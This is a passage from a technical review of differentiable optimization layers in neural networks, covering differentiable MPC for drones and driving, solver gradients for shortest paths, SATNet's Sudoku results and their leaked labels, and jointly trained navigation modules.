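Substituting this rule back into the quadratic gives $V_t$ and $v_t$, and the solver moves on to step $t-1$. This is value iteration with a formula in place of a table of values. After reaching the first step, the solver sweeps forward from $x_{\text{init}}$, applying the rules in order. In the one-step example, the rule is $u = 0.75 - 0.75x$.

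To get the gradients, the paper uses the KKT conditions. Each dynamics equation has a multiplier $\lambda_{t+1}$, which equals the rate at which the remaining cost rises with $x_{t+1}$. The conditions are linear in the trajectory and the multipliers, so for some matrix $S$ built from the $C_t$ and $F_t$,

$$S\begin{bmatrix}\tau^\star\\ \lambda^\star\end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix}c\\ f\end{bmatrix}$$

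with $x_{\text{init}}$ included in $f$. By the implicit function theorem, the gradients of a loss $\ell$ require one more solve with the same matrix:

$$S\begin{bmatrix}d\\ d_\lambda\end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix}\nabla_{\tau^\star}\ell\\ 0\end{bmatrix}$$

The two systems differ only on the right-hand side. The second is therefore another LQR problem, in which the loss gradient replaces $c$, while $f$ and $x_{\text{init}}$ are zero. The same solver can handle it and reuse the matrix factorizations from the first solve. The gradients are then

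$$\begin{aligned}\nabla_{c_t}\ell &= d_t, & \nabla_{C_t}\ell &= \tfrac12\left(d_t\,\tau_t^{\star\top} + \tau_t^\star\, d_t^\top\right),\\ \nabla_{f_t}\ell &= d_{\lambda_{t+1}}, & \nabla_{F_t}\ell &= d_{\lambda_{t+1}}\tau_t^{\star\top} + \lambda_{t+1}^\star\, d_t^\top\end{aligned}$$

(The paper shifts its numbering of the multipliers partway through, so its formula for $f_t$ has the index $t$ instead of $t+1$.)

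If the loss for the one-step controller rises by 1 for each unit of $u$, the second problem is to minimize $\tfrac12\cdot 3d^2 + \tfrac12 d^2 + d$, which gives $d = -0.25$. The robot misses the goal by $0.75 - 1 = -0.25$. The gradient with respect to $q$ is the product of these two numbers, 0.0625, as before.

### Nonlinear dynamics and the fixed point

Pendulums and cars have nonlinear dynamics, so the paper's solver starts with a guessed trajectory. Around this guess, it approximates the cost with a quadratic function and the dynamics with a linear one. It solves the resulting problem within the lower and upper limits on each control, then repeats these steps around the new trajectory. The solver has reached a fixed point when solving the approximate problem returns the same trajectory used to build it.

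At a fixed point, the backward pass needs only the last approximate problem. It solves an LQR problem as before but sets $d$ to zero for every control at a limit.

The paper treats the resulting gradient as exact, but in general it is exact only for linear dynamics. The last approximation leaves out the curvature of the dynamics, which the full formula for implicit differentiation includes. The solver by Chen and colleagues, for example, uses the second derivatives of both the constraints and the cost.

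If the solver stops before reaching a fixed point, its answer does not satisfy the KKT conditions, so the backward pass differentiates equations that do not hold there. For example, if a solver for the one-step problem stopped at $u = 0.6$, the formula would multiply $d = -0.25$ by a miss of −0.4 and return 0.1 instead of 0.0625. Neither number necessarily matches the true sensitivity of the unfinished answer, which depends on the starting guess and the steps taken so far.

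### Learning from an expert's actions

Amos, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues first tested whether a controller could recover unknown linear dynamics by imitating another controller's actions. The states and controls had three dimensions each, and the horizon was five steps. Training found the true dynamics from four of eight random starting points. In the other four trials, it got stuck and the learned model drifted far from the true one, even though each control problem was easy to solve.

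The main experiments used two textbook tasks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a moving cart. The expert used MPC with the true cost and dynamics. The learner was given the form of the equations but had to learn the physical constants, which were mass, length and gravity for the pendulum, and two masses, length and gravity for the cart. In some versions it also had to learn the cost, as a goal state and a set of weights. Learning the goal and the weights together was unstable, so the researchers alternated between them every ten passes through the data.

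In nearly every case, the MPC learner imitated the expert much better than an LSTM network trained on the same trajectories, and it often recovered the true cost and dynamics. When only the dynamics were unknown, it did as well as system identification, the standard method of fitting a model to observed state changes, even though it was trained only on the expert's controls. The MPC learner's advantage over the LSTM is less impressive because it had only a handful of numbers to find, while the LSTM had to learn the physics and the planning from scratch.

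In a further test, which is more informative about end-to-end training, the expert's pendulum had damping and a wind force that the learner's equations could not represent. The model fitted by system identification predicted the next state slightly better, but the model trained on the imitation loss produced better actions. On the puddle grid, too, the most accurate model available was not the best one for control.

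### Racing a drone by trial and error

Imitation learning needs an expert, whose data rarely cover every situation. Romero and colleagues instead trained an MPC with reinforcement learning to fly a racing drone through gates. They used an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates future reward. The actor ends in a differentiable MPC that uses a physical model of the drone.

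A small network takes the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates, and outputs the cost for each step of the MPC's plan. The drone earns a reward for progress towards the next gate, 10 points for passing it and −10 for a collision. During training, random noise on the MPC's output lets the drone try new actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, then makes the more successful actions more likely. Its gradient passes through the MPC to the cost network.

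The researchers compared this design with an ordinary network trained by PPO and with a hand-designed MPC that tracks a reference trajectory. In simulation, they started the drone anywhere in a cube 3 metres wide, although training had used a cube of 1 metre. In a separate test, a gust pushed the drone with 1.5 times its own weight. The share of successful flights was:

| Test | Ordinary network | Tracking MPC | Actor-critic MPC |
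|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal track, wider starts | 74.8% | 64.9% | 90.4% |
| Vertical track, wider starts | 53.6% | 72.3% | 64.5% |
| Vertical track with gust | 6.5% | 0% | 83.3% |

The tracking MPC won on the vertical track by flying slowly. It cut its thrust and let the drone fall, averaging 4.3 metres per second, while the actor-critic MPC averaged 10.1. The gust result is striking because none of the controllers had trained with wind, but it covers only one kind of disturbance.

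Under familiar conditions, the MPC did not improve speed. On a real drone, it completed a demanding track in 5.40 seconds per lap with a success rate of 87.5%, compared with 5.39 seconds and 85.7% for the ordinary network. It was also much slower to train and run, even with a plan of only two steps. The MPC version took 11.5 hours to train and 13.5 milliseconds to choose an action, while the ordinary network took 21 minutes and 0.5 milliseconds.

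The drone's MPC can enforce limits on the controls but not on the state, so it has no explicit constraint against hitting a gate and has to avoid collisions through its learned cost function.

### Adding constraints to a driving policy

Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, used MPC to add such rules to a network that could already drive. Their teacher was a reactive policy trained by PPO in self-play, where copies of the policy drove all the cars in a simulator. They kept most of this network but replaced its last part, the action head, with an MPC. A new linear layer converts the network's activations into the targets and cost weights for a one-second plan of ten steps.

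The MPC has two kinds of state constraint. The first is a straight boundary on each side of the car at each step of the plan, which follows the road edge with an allowance for the car's size and a 20-centimetre margin. The second is an ellipse around each of the four nearest road users, whose future positions the MPC predicts by assuming constant speed and direction. The ellipse fully covers both cars when they point the same way, but only approximately in crossing traffic.

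The student learned through DAgger, a form of imitation learning. At first the teacher drove all the cars, and the student learned to predict the teacher's actions. The student then took over more and more of the driving, while the teacher kept labeling each situation with the action it would have taken. This also taught the student to recover from its own mistakes, which a student trained only on the teacher's driving never sees.

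The constraints are soft because a strict constraint to stay on the road would leave the MPC problem with no solution if the car had already left it. Hartmann and Naghizadeh give each constraint a slack variable, which measures the size of the violation, and add a penalty on the slack to the objective.

In the one-step controller, we can replace the cap with $u \le 0.5 + s$, where $s \ge 0$ is the slack, and add the penalty $\rho s$ to the cost. At $u = 0.5$, increasing $u$ reduces the original cost at a rate of 1. If $\rho$ is above 1, the penalty grows faster than the original cost falls, so the action stays at 0.5. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the action rises to 0.625.

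Learned cost weights can grow until the penalty for violating a constraint is too small to enforce it. Multiplying both $q$ and $r$ by 4 leaves the uncapped action at 0.75, but exceeding the cap now reduces the cost by four times as much. A penalty of 2, which was enough before, now allows an action of 0.625. Hartmann and Naghizadeh had this problem in an early version with the penalty fixed at 100. Training raised the cost weights to a total of about 825 per step, and the constraints were then only weakly enforced.

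They solved this by making the weights at each step add up to 1 and setting the slack penalty to 1. But every step of the plan then counted equally, and the student could not follow the teacher where the teacher's path crossed a boundary. So they added a learned weight for each step that scales its costs and slack penalty together.

In single training runs of the larger student, these details strongly affected the failure rate (collisions plus driving off the road, per vehicle) on 250 validation scenes. The rate was 0.045 without state constraints. Adding both kinds of constraint only after training raised it to 0.307, so the network has to train with them. Training with free weights gave 0.110, and fixing their sum gave 0.158. With the additional weight for each step, the rate fell to 0.050.

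### Results on new roads

Hartmann and Naghizadeh tested students of a small and a large teacher on three sets of scenes. The teachers had trained on maps from CARLA, a driving simulator, and nuPlan, a planning benchmark. The third set came from the Waymo Open Dataset, which neither teachers nor students had seen in training. For comparison, the researchers also trained students with an ordinary output layer and students with an MPC that had no state constraints. The failure rates for students are averages over nine training runs, while each teacher is a single policy:

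| Teacher size | Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Teacher | .245 | .181 | .298 |
| Small | Ordinary student | .226 | .205 | .299 |
| Small | MPC without state constraints | .224 | .220 | .280 |
| Small | MPC with state constraints | .180 | .180 | .261 |
| Large | Teacher | .052 | .039 | .059 |
| Large | Ordinary student | .050 | .040 | .059 |
| Large | MPC without state constraints | .052 | .044 | .059 |
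| Large | MPC with state constraints | .053 | .035 | .046 |

The large teacher's constrained student failed 22% less often than the teacher on the Waymo scenes and reached as many goals. The other two students did no better than the teacher there, so the improvement came from the constraints, not from retraining or planning itself. Most of the improvement came from driving off the road less often. On CARLA, where the large teacher already drove well, the constraints made no difference to its student. The small teacher often failed on CARLA, and the constraints helped its student most there.

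The constraints used ground-truth map data, so they contained no perception errors. Hartmann and Naghizadeh describe them as an independent check on the policy, and suggest that a separate vision system could supply the information on a real road. In the simulator, however, the teacher's input also included the road boundaries, so the tests did not involve a second source of information. A real system could misplace a boundary, and the MPC would then steer by the wrong boundary. Even with perfect maps, soft constraints and a one-second plan do not guarantee safety. The constraints do give engineers explicit rules to check after a failure, but the learned costs may not explain the car's behaviour.

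Each training label took about eight to ten times as long to produce and learn from for the constrained student as for the ordinary one. For the large policy, the extra training still took only 2.0 to 3.3 hours, compared with 11.4 hours for the teacher. For the small policy, the teacher trained in an hour and the constrained student took 2.8 to 4.7 hours.

### Solvers for graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) made a study of this size practical. They are fast when they can do many similar calculations at once. The backward recursion for LQR is sequential, because each time step needs the result from the one after it, but training can solve thousands of separate control problems in parallel.

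*mpc.pytorch*, the solver released with the 2018 paper, showed no substantial speed-up on a GPU in timings reported in *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025), and it failed to converge when control limits were tight. The GPU and CPU tests used slightly different dynamics, so the speed comparison was not well controlled. According to Hartmann and Naghizadeh, Adabag and colleagues achieved large speed-ups on batches of problems in 2025, and WarpMPC (Hose and colleagues, 2026) improved on those speed-ups. Hartmann and Naghizadeh used WarpMPC for their own training.

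Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboMPC*, addressed a second weakness, the narrow range of problems that differentiable GPU solvers could handle. For example, *mpc.pytorch* accepts limits on controls but not on states. TurboMPC also supports state constraints, slack variables, penalties on abrupt control changes, and more stable ways of simulating stiff dynamics, such as those of a tyre at the limit of its grip. It approximates the nonlinear problem with a series of quadratic programs. It solves each one by alternating between solving a linear system that covers the whole horizon and taking a simple step that moves the result back within the constraints. It computes the gradient by applying implicit differentiation to the constraints that are active at the solution.

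Bravo-Palacios and colleagues report that their solver ran up to 15 times faster than the best differentiable solvers on CPUs and up to 58 times faster than those on GPUs. These are the best cases from their own tests. They also ran the controller on a full-size Lexus, where it kept the car under control with a horizon of more than 8,000 steps, eight times the longest that worked with the baseline solver. In another experiment, they solved batches of problems to tune the controller's settings automatically, and the car then drove significantly faster than with settings chosen by hand.

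TurboMPC penalizes the square of the slack instead of the slack itself. This keeps the problem smooth, but no finite penalty weight enforces an active constraint exactly. In the one-step example, the action still rises to about 0.51 with a penalty of $\tfrac12\cdot 100\,s^2$.

### Choosing the horizon and the training signal

A longer horizon lets the controller prepare for events further ahead but takes longer to solve. In the drone experiments, the solver took 13.5 milliseconds for a two-step horizon, 37.5 for five steps and 69.9 for ten. The drone needed a new action every 20 milliseconds, so only the two-step version was fast enough. Much of the controller's foresight must therefore have come from the learned cost.

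*ZipMPC* trains a cost to make a short-horizon MPC act like a long-horizon one. A network uses the curvature of the race track far ahead to set the short-horizon MPC's cost, so that the car starts preparing for bends beyond the end of its plan. On 1,000 starting states, a five-step controller with a hand-written cost differed from an 18-step one by an average of 0.194. The learned cost reduced this error to 0.065. A network that imitated the long-horizon controller directly, with no MPC, had an error of 0.081. When the short controller planned ten steps and the long one 25, *ZipMPC* had an error of 0.043, compared with 0.088 for the hand-written cost and 0.108 for the direct network.

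*Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control* (Le, Tumu and Mangharam, 2026) reduces the horizon to a single step. The controller samples possible controls, predicts one step ahead for each, and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. A network learns where to sample, and training adjusts the network and the cost together over long simulated trajectories. The cost weights add up to 1 here too, because otherwise training could change their overall scale without changing their relative importance. The controller again treats state constraints only as penalties.

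If the designer already has a good teacher or a slower controller to copy, imitation takes much less computation than reinforcement learning, as the driving study shows. Reinforcement learning needs far more solver calls, but it can find behaviour that no teacher has demonstrated and can use rewards that have no gradient. Hartmann and Naghizadeh describe a recent method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that trains much more efficiently by also taking gradients through the simulator. The method requires both the simulator and the reward to be differentiable.

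Designers without a teacher can also train the cost on the MPC's own predictions, adjusting it to improve the predicted trajectories. Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* that the gradients from this method have little noise but inherit every error in the model. For example, if the model overestimates the tyres' grip, training may favour costs that send the real car off the track. Reinforcement learning uses the results of driving the car instead of the model's predictions, but its gradient estimates are noisy.

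Zarrouki and colleagues kept the measured return as the objective and used the solver's gradients only as bounded guidance. They tested this on two simulated race cars whose controllers had deliberately inaccurate models. Their method matched the best result of ordinary PPO with up to 70.6% fewer samples, and its return was at least 54% better than when training used the solver's gradients alone.

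## Embedding shortest-path, Sudoku and satisfiability solvers

Differentiable MPC chooses continuous quantities such as thrust or steering speed, but many other problems have discrete answers. A route either crosses a cell or avoids it, and a Sudoku cell holds exactly one digit. When the designer knows the rules of such a problem, as in route planning, the network only has to supply the solver's inputs. Otherwise, training has to find the rules too, which is much harder, especially if the network must also learn to recognize the symbols they apply to.

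### Known rules: routes on game maps

Vlastelica and colleagues (2019) tested their gradient for black-box solvers on terrain images from the strategy game *Warcraft II*. Each terrain type has a fixed crossing cost, which is not given to the network. A convolutional network predicts a cost for every tile from the image, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the lowest total cost from the top left corner to the bottom right. The training set for each map size had 10,000 maps, each labelled with a correct route. The loss counted the tiles on which the predicted and correct routes differed.

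For comparison, the researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, to predict the route with no solver. The table gives the share of maps on which each network found a route of the lowest possible cost:

| Map size | With Dijkstra, training maps | With Dijkstra, new maps | ResNet18, training maps | ResNet18, new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12×12 | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% | 23.0% |
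| 18×18 | 98.9% | 94.4% | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 24×24 | 97.8% | 94.4% | 100% | 0% |
| 30×30 | 97.4% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 0% |

ResNet18 memorized its training maps and barely generalized to larger new ones. It was a weak baseline, though, because nothing in it ensures that the chosen tiles form a connected route, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm always returns one. Vlastelica and colleagues included ResNet18 only as a sanity check. They did not compare their network with an ordinary planner that used a separately trained terrain classifier, a combination that outperformed value iteration networks on the Mars photographs.

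A second experiment used pictures of 100 national flags. The network placed each flag at a point on a globe, and a solver found the shortest round trip through the points. The training labels were the correct tours of the countries' capitals. With 40 flags per tour, the network found the exact tour in 96.7% of new cases, while ResNet18 found it in none. A plot of ten capitals in Southeast Asia and Australia shows that their learned positions closely matched the real ones, after allowing for a rotation of the globe. This is unusually good evidence that learned algorithm inputs represent what the designer intended. With 10,000 training tours of 40 flags, each capital appears in about 4,000 tours, so the network has little freedom to put it in the wrong place.

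### Routes around moving obstacles

Vlastelica and colleagues used the same gradient in their 2021 neuro-algorithmic policies, in which a network predicts separate cell costs for each future time step. The solver works on a stack of copies of the grid, one per time step, and each move or wait leads to the next copy. If a box will cross a cell at step 3, the cell has a very high cost in the third copy only, and the cheapest route may be to wait one step before crossing that cell.

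Training only requires the expert's route to have the lowest total cost, so the network could learn costs that make it only slightly better than another route. A small error on a new level would then change the chosen route. To prevent this, the researchers slightly raise the costs along the expert's route during training and lower all the others, so the network has to learn a clear gap between them.

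They trained on between 1 and 1,000 levels of several small games and tested on 1,000 unseen levels. In a maze game, their policy solved nearly 80% of the unseen levels after training on only 100. Two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DrAC (a PPO variant that alters the training images to improve generalization), did not reach this rate with 1,000 training levels. When trained on 1,000 levels, the policy matched PPO trained on 200,000. In a game with moving boxes on a 5×5 grid, it solved a third of the unseen levels after training on 30 expert trajectories, while a ResNet18 that imitated the same expert solved fewer than 5%.

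The comparison with the imitating ResNet18 is the fairest because both networks had the same data. The reinforcement learning methods had no expert, but they collected about 200 million steps of experience, against at most about 100,000 for the new policy. The expert also suited the policy well, since in most of the games the researchers generated the expert's trajectories by running Dijkstra's algorithm on hand-labelled costs. The policy needs a known, fixed grid with five actions, so they had to change Leaper to move in grid steps. Even with this change, DrAC succeeded on more of Leaper's unseen levels than the policy did, though it took longer routes.

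Neural A*, by Yonetani and colleagues (2020), embeds A* search, which first explores the cells that seem to lie on a short route to the goal. According to Vlastelica and colleagues, Neural A*, unlike their policy, does not use costs that change over time, choose intermediate goals, or replan as the agent moves.

### Learning the rules of Sudoku

A designer who does not know the rules can make the constraints trainable. OptNet, Amos and Kolter's quadratic-program layer, allows this and can learn 4×4 Sudoku. Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) found in *SATNet* that OptNet had made little progress on the usual 9×9 board after a few days of training. The larger board has 729 yes-or-no variables (nine possible digits in each of 81 cells) instead of 64. Because the time to factorize the KKT matrix grows with the cube of its size, each solve should take roughly a thousand times as long.

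SATNet replaces the quadratic program with a satisfiability problem, which consists of clauses over variables that are true or false, such as "the top left cell contains 5". Each clause lists conditions and is satisfied if at least one holds. For example, the rule that two cells in a row cannot both contain 5 becomes the clause "the first cell does not contain 5, or the second does not". Maximum satisfiability (MAXSAT) is the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. SATNet solves a smooth version of it in four steps.

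1. Each variable $i$ becomes a vector $v_i$ of length 1, and one more vector, $v_\top$, stands for "true". The angle between them gives the probability that the variable is true:

$$P_i = \frac{\arccos(-v_i \cdot v_\top)}{\pi}$$

The probability is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they point in opposite directions, and 0.5 if they are at right angles.

2. Each clause $j$ becomes a row of weights $S_{ji}$, and the solver looks for vectors that minimize

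$$\sum_j \Big\lVert \sum_i S_{ji}\, v_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where $i$ also runs over $\top$. For the clause "$a$ or $b$", the weights are 1, 1 and −1 (for $v_\top$), apart from a scale factor. The penalty is then $\lVert v_a + v_b - v_\top\rVert^2$. It equals 1 if either variable or both are true, and 9 if both are false.

3. The solver holds the known variables fixed, gives the others random directions, and updates them one at a time. It adds up the other vectors, weighted by the clauses they share with the variable, and points the variable's vector in the opposite direction to this sum. If $a$ is false, $v_a = -v_\top$ and the sum for $b$ is $v_a - v_\top = -2v_\top$. The new $v_b$ is therefore $v_\top$, so the solver has worked out that $b$ must be true. It repeats the updates until the vectors stop changing.

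4. The formula in step 1 turns the angles back into probabilities. At test time, the user can round these to true or false.

The smooth problem can have solutions that match no true-or-false assignment. If neither $a$ nor $b$ is known, their vectors can lie 60 degrees to either side of $v_\top$. Their sum is then exactly $v_\top$, the penalty falls to 0, and each variable is true with probability 2/3.

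For the backward pass, Wang and colleagues apply implicit differentiation to the fixed point of the updates and solve the resulting linear system with similar updates. This gives gradients for the known variables, which an image network might supply, and for the weights $S$. Training produces the clauses by adjusting arbitrary initial weights until the solver completes the training puzzles correctly. The Sudoku model had 600 clauses, while the usual encoding of the rules takes several thousand, so its learned rows are unlikely to be readable as individual Sudoku rules.

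The training set had 9,000 puzzles and the test set 1,000, with an average of 36.2 cells already filled in. Wang and colleagues compared SATNet with two convolutional networks, one of which also received a mask of the empty cells. The share of test boards solved completely was:

| Puzzle | SATNet | Convolutional network with mask | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Sudoku | 98.3% | 15.1% | 0.04% |
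| Sudoku with its variables shuffled | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Images of digits | 63.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

The shuffle reordered the variables in the same way for every board, so neighbouring cells were no longer together, but the rules connecting them stayed the same. SATNet's unchanged score is strong evidence that it learned those rules from the examples. However, its puzzles were fairly easy, since a Sudoku can have as few as 17 filled cells. An ordinary solver that is given the rules can solve every puzzle.

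The result in the last row attracted the most attention. In this "visual Sudoku" task, a convolutional network classified an image of a handwritten digit in each cell and passed its predictions to SATNet. Such a network classifies about 99.2% of digits correctly, so it gets all 36.2 digits on an average board right about 74.7% of the time ($0.992^{36.2}$). Compared with that ceiling, 63.2% looked very good for a system that seemed to have learned both the digits and the rules from completed boards.

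### The leaked labels

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2020) showed that the system had received digit labels after all. The loss compared all 81 cells of the output with the correct board, including those already filled in. This is harmless in ordinary Sudoku, where SATNet copies the filled cells unchanged and they are always right. In visual Sudoku, SATNet copies the image network's guesses instead. If the network read a 3 as an 8, the loss compared the 8 with the correct 3, and the correction went directly back to the image network. Across 9,000 boards, this amounts to about 326,000 digit labels.

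Chang and colleagues masked the filled cells out of the loss and trained with ten random seeds. Accuracy on visual Sudoku was 0% in every run, and the image network never learned to read digits better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary Sudoku was 97.6% with and without the mask. Even with the leak left in, eight of the ten visual Sudoku runs failed completely, and average accuracy was only 11.9%. In the runs that worked, SATNet learned the puzzle only after the image network could read digits, and accuracy on whole boards stayed at zero until then.

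The experiment concerns grounding, the match between an internal symbol and the thing it names. Without the leak, each half of the system depends on the other, because SATNet can't learn the rules while the digit predictions are noise, and the image network gets no useful correction from a solver with the wrong rules. Training failed even though gradients reached every weight. Chang and colleagues therefore distinguish end-to-end gradient-based optimization, which SATNet made possible, from end-to-end learning, which it did not achieve here.

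Chang and colleagues also devised a much easier test. The image network reads one digit and sets one of ten input variables, and SATNet has to learn which output variable goes with each input. When both parts used a learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs did no better than chance. Average accuracy was 19.9%, compared with 72.1% when two ordinary layers replaced SATNet. Lowering the image network's learning rate by a factor of 100 raised accuracy to 96.3%, and changes to its optimizer and output layer raised it to 99.1%. SATNet can therefore learn an easy grounding task if its users tune it carefully, but every model that Chang and colleagues tried still failed at visual Sudoku without the leak.

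*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021) addresses this problem with a pre-training stage that prepares the image network without digit labels and a "proofreading" method that further improves the results. The paper claims full accuracy on visual Sudoku with the leak closed. If that holds, the joint system can learn once the image network has a reasonable start, which is consistent with the order of events in SATNet's successful runs. When digit labels are available, Chang and colleagues recommend training a digit classifier directly, which is simpler.

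### Differentiable symbolic planning in 2026

Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning*, return to hand-written rules but let the planner correct an image network that already works. Their main task is Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one at a time. The image network gives a probability $F_{z,x}$ that block $z$ rests on block $x$. A block can move only if nothing is on it, so its degree of being clear is

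$$c(x) = \prod_{z \ne x}\left(1 - F_{z,x}\right)$$

If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to $b$ being on $c$, and no other block is on $c$, then $c$ is only 0.1 clear, and the planner can move only a tenth of it. Gradient descent on the actions therefore leads the planner to move $b$ away first. The planner optimizes three steps at a time, carries out the high-confidence moves, and plans again.

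On images with three to five blocks, the system solved 596 of 600 problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model from 2024, had solved 587. Neither result is impressive as planning, because five blocks have only 501 arrangements and breadth-first search finds the shortest plan immediately. Only about 59% of the system's valid plans were the shortest possible.

Another test used 100 problems with blurred images. The planner solved 59 with the image network frozen, and 83 when gradients from the planning loss could adjust that network while the planner worked on each problem. With this freedom, the system could also lower its loss by misreading the starting image as one closer to the goal. Wei and AbdAlmageed therefore added a penalty for moving far from the original reading. They also executed every plan under the true rules, which confirmed the 83 successes.

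With new hand-written rules, the same method solved 196 of 200 delivery problems but only 33 of 55 Sokoban problems. Wei and AbdAlmageed acknowledge that they tested only domains with few objects and few kinds of action.

*Differentiable Symbolic Planning* (Oruganti, 2026) uses a similar name for something quite different. Its network takes a graph and outputs yes or no to questions such as whether a route exists on a grid, whether a formula is satisfiable, or whether a path joins two nodes. It contains no hand-written rules and produces no plans. In each of four rounds, the network exchanges information between neighbouring nodes and applies 12 learned "rules", which are vectors of numbers. A running total $\Phi$, the global feasibility signal, accumulates evidence that the answer is yes.

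After training on 10,000 grids of 8×8 cells, the network was right on 97.4% of 16×16 grids, compared with 81.1% for a standard graph network. The margins were smaller for formulas with 20 variables (96.4% against 93.8%) and for graphs with 30 nodes (82.7% against 80.5%). All three benchmarks are synthetic and small. Breadth-first search solves the grid and graph problems perfectly, and a computer can try all of the roughly one million assignments of 20 variables. If each of the four rounds passes information only between adjacent cells, as the description suggests, the network cannot trace a long route across a 16×16 grid. It probably relies partly on averages over the whole grid, which may not predict the answer on other kinds of maps.

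Oruganti calls $\Phi$ interpretable because it averaged +18.0 on feasible grids and −13.5 on infeasible ones, although training never specified its values. But the infeasible values had a standard deviation of 15.9. If they followed a bell curve, about a fifth would be positive, so a positive $\Phi$ does not reliably mean that a route exists. The published equations also cannot produce these averages. They change $\Phi$ by less than 1 in each of four steps, so two grids with the same starting value must end less than 8 apart, but the averages are 31.5 apart. Removing $\Phi$ cut accuracy on the larger grids from 98.0% to 64.0%, which is evidence that the network uses it. The score without the whole module is less certain because the paper reports 59.7% in one table and 78.4% in another.

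### Signs of trouble

A zero gradient from the black-box formula is harmless if the solver's answer is already correct, but if the answer is wrong, $\lambda$ is too small and the encoder learns nothing from that example. To detect this, developers can log how often the gradient is zero on examples with a positive loss. A gradient that stays constant for many steps is normal, because it changes only when the solver returns a different answer for the original or the shifted costs.

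SATNet gives no such clear signal, since its gradients can be nonzero even when training fails. In the failed runs, accuracy on whole boards stayed at zero throughout training, even when the image network had slowly learned to read digits. Running several seeds is the easiest safeguard, because a single lucky run would have hidden these failures.

A model can produce correct outputs from the wrong symbols. In the one-digit test, the image network could label every 3 as "7" as long as SATNet learned to turn "7" back into 3. Any one-to-one renaming works, so there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, perfect solutions, and only one uses the intended names. This is a simple case of a reasoning shortcut. A few hundred labelled images, kept out of training, are enough to reveal it. Developers should also check which parts of the output the loss covers, because a leak like SATNet's trains the image network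 on the symbol labels, and the symbols may be wrong once those labels are removed.

Solve time matters more in training than in use. Training for 50 epochs on 10,000 examples takes a million solver calls if each example needs one call in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. Run one after another, these calls add about 17 minutes at a millisecond each, or more than 11 days at a second each. The *Warcraft* networks trained in under two hours, and in that series of experiments the solver took up most of the training time only on the large flag tours.

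## Training several modules together

The visual Sudoku system had only two modules, one to read the digits and one to solve the puzzle. A robot or self-driving car usually has a longer chain. A mapping module locates the walls or roads, and a localization module estimates the vehicle's position among them. On a road, a prediction module also forecasts where other vehicles will go. A planner then chooses a route or trajectory, and a controller turns it into steering and acceleration.

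Engineers usually train or tune each module for its own job. A localizer, for example, learns from recorded positions to reduce its position error. End-to-end training instead corrects the localizer when a different estimate would have led to a better action, and ignores position errors that don't affect the action.

### A map learned from navigation errors

Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, joined a learned mapper to a learned planner. The mapper turns each camera image into a grid of features $f'_t$ seen from above, with a confidence $c'_t$ for each cell. The system shifts and rotates the previous map to allow for the robot's movement, then blends the two:

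$$f_t = \frac{f_{t-1}\,c_{t-1} + f'_t\,c'_t}{c_{t-1} + c'_t}, \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} + c'_t$$

A value iteration network plans on the mapper's output at several scales. The training data contained the best move from each position but no correct maps, so the mapper learned only from errors in the robot's moves.

The researchers trained the system on scans of two buildings and tested it on one floor of a third. With a colour camera, it reached the goal within 199 steps in 80.0% of trials, compared with 69.5% for an LSTM. With a depth camera, which measures distances directly, the system succeeded in 89.3% of trials and the LSTM in 88.5%.

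Gupta and colleagues did not test a learned mapper trained separately and then connected to the planner. In their closest comparison, they replaced the learned mapper with a fixed one that marks measured depth points on a grid, and success within 39 steps fell from 79.5% to 62.9%. Joint training may not explain the difference, because a learned mapper can also predict unseen areas, such as the room behind a doorway. When the researchers trained the mapper directly to predict free space, its average precision was 78.4, against 56.1 for the fixed mapper. A separately trained mapper might therefore have achieved much of the same gain.

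An ordinary pipeline that builds a geometric map and finds the shortest path on it did slightly better than the jointly trained system with depth images, reaching the goal in 90.7% of trials against 88.7%. With colour images, the ordinary pipeline reached the goal in only 17.7% of trials, against 80.6%, because its maps left out blank walls and contained stray points that looked like obstacles. Both systems received exact data on the robot's movements, so the simulations did not test whether joint training can make up for localization errors.

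### Four modules, trained apart and together

Karkus, Ma and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their 2019 navigation task. Their full system has a vision network, a filter, a value iteration planner and a local controller. The filter keeps a probability for each state the robot could be in, and the local controller steers round furniture that is missing from the floor plan. For separate training, each module learned from labelled data for its own job. For joint training, the modules learned from an expert's actions. The table gives the share of 500 new environments in which the robot reached the goal:

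| Task | Modules | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known position, long planning horizon | Planner | 100% | 100% |
| Known position, horizon of 25 steps | Planner | 59.0% | 97.8% |
| Unknown position | Filter and planner | 63.8% | 99.6% |
| Unknown position, camera images | Vision, filter and planner | 61.8% | 98.8% |
| The same, with furniture missing from the map | All four | 76.6% | 99.4% |

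Joint training made no difference when the planner was already adequate. But when the robot's position was unknown, the planner chose moves as if all uncertainty would disappear after the next one. With separately trained modules, the robot often stood still or moved back and forth. Joint training gave the planner a large penalty for standing still and changed its transition model so that the robot no longer got stuck.

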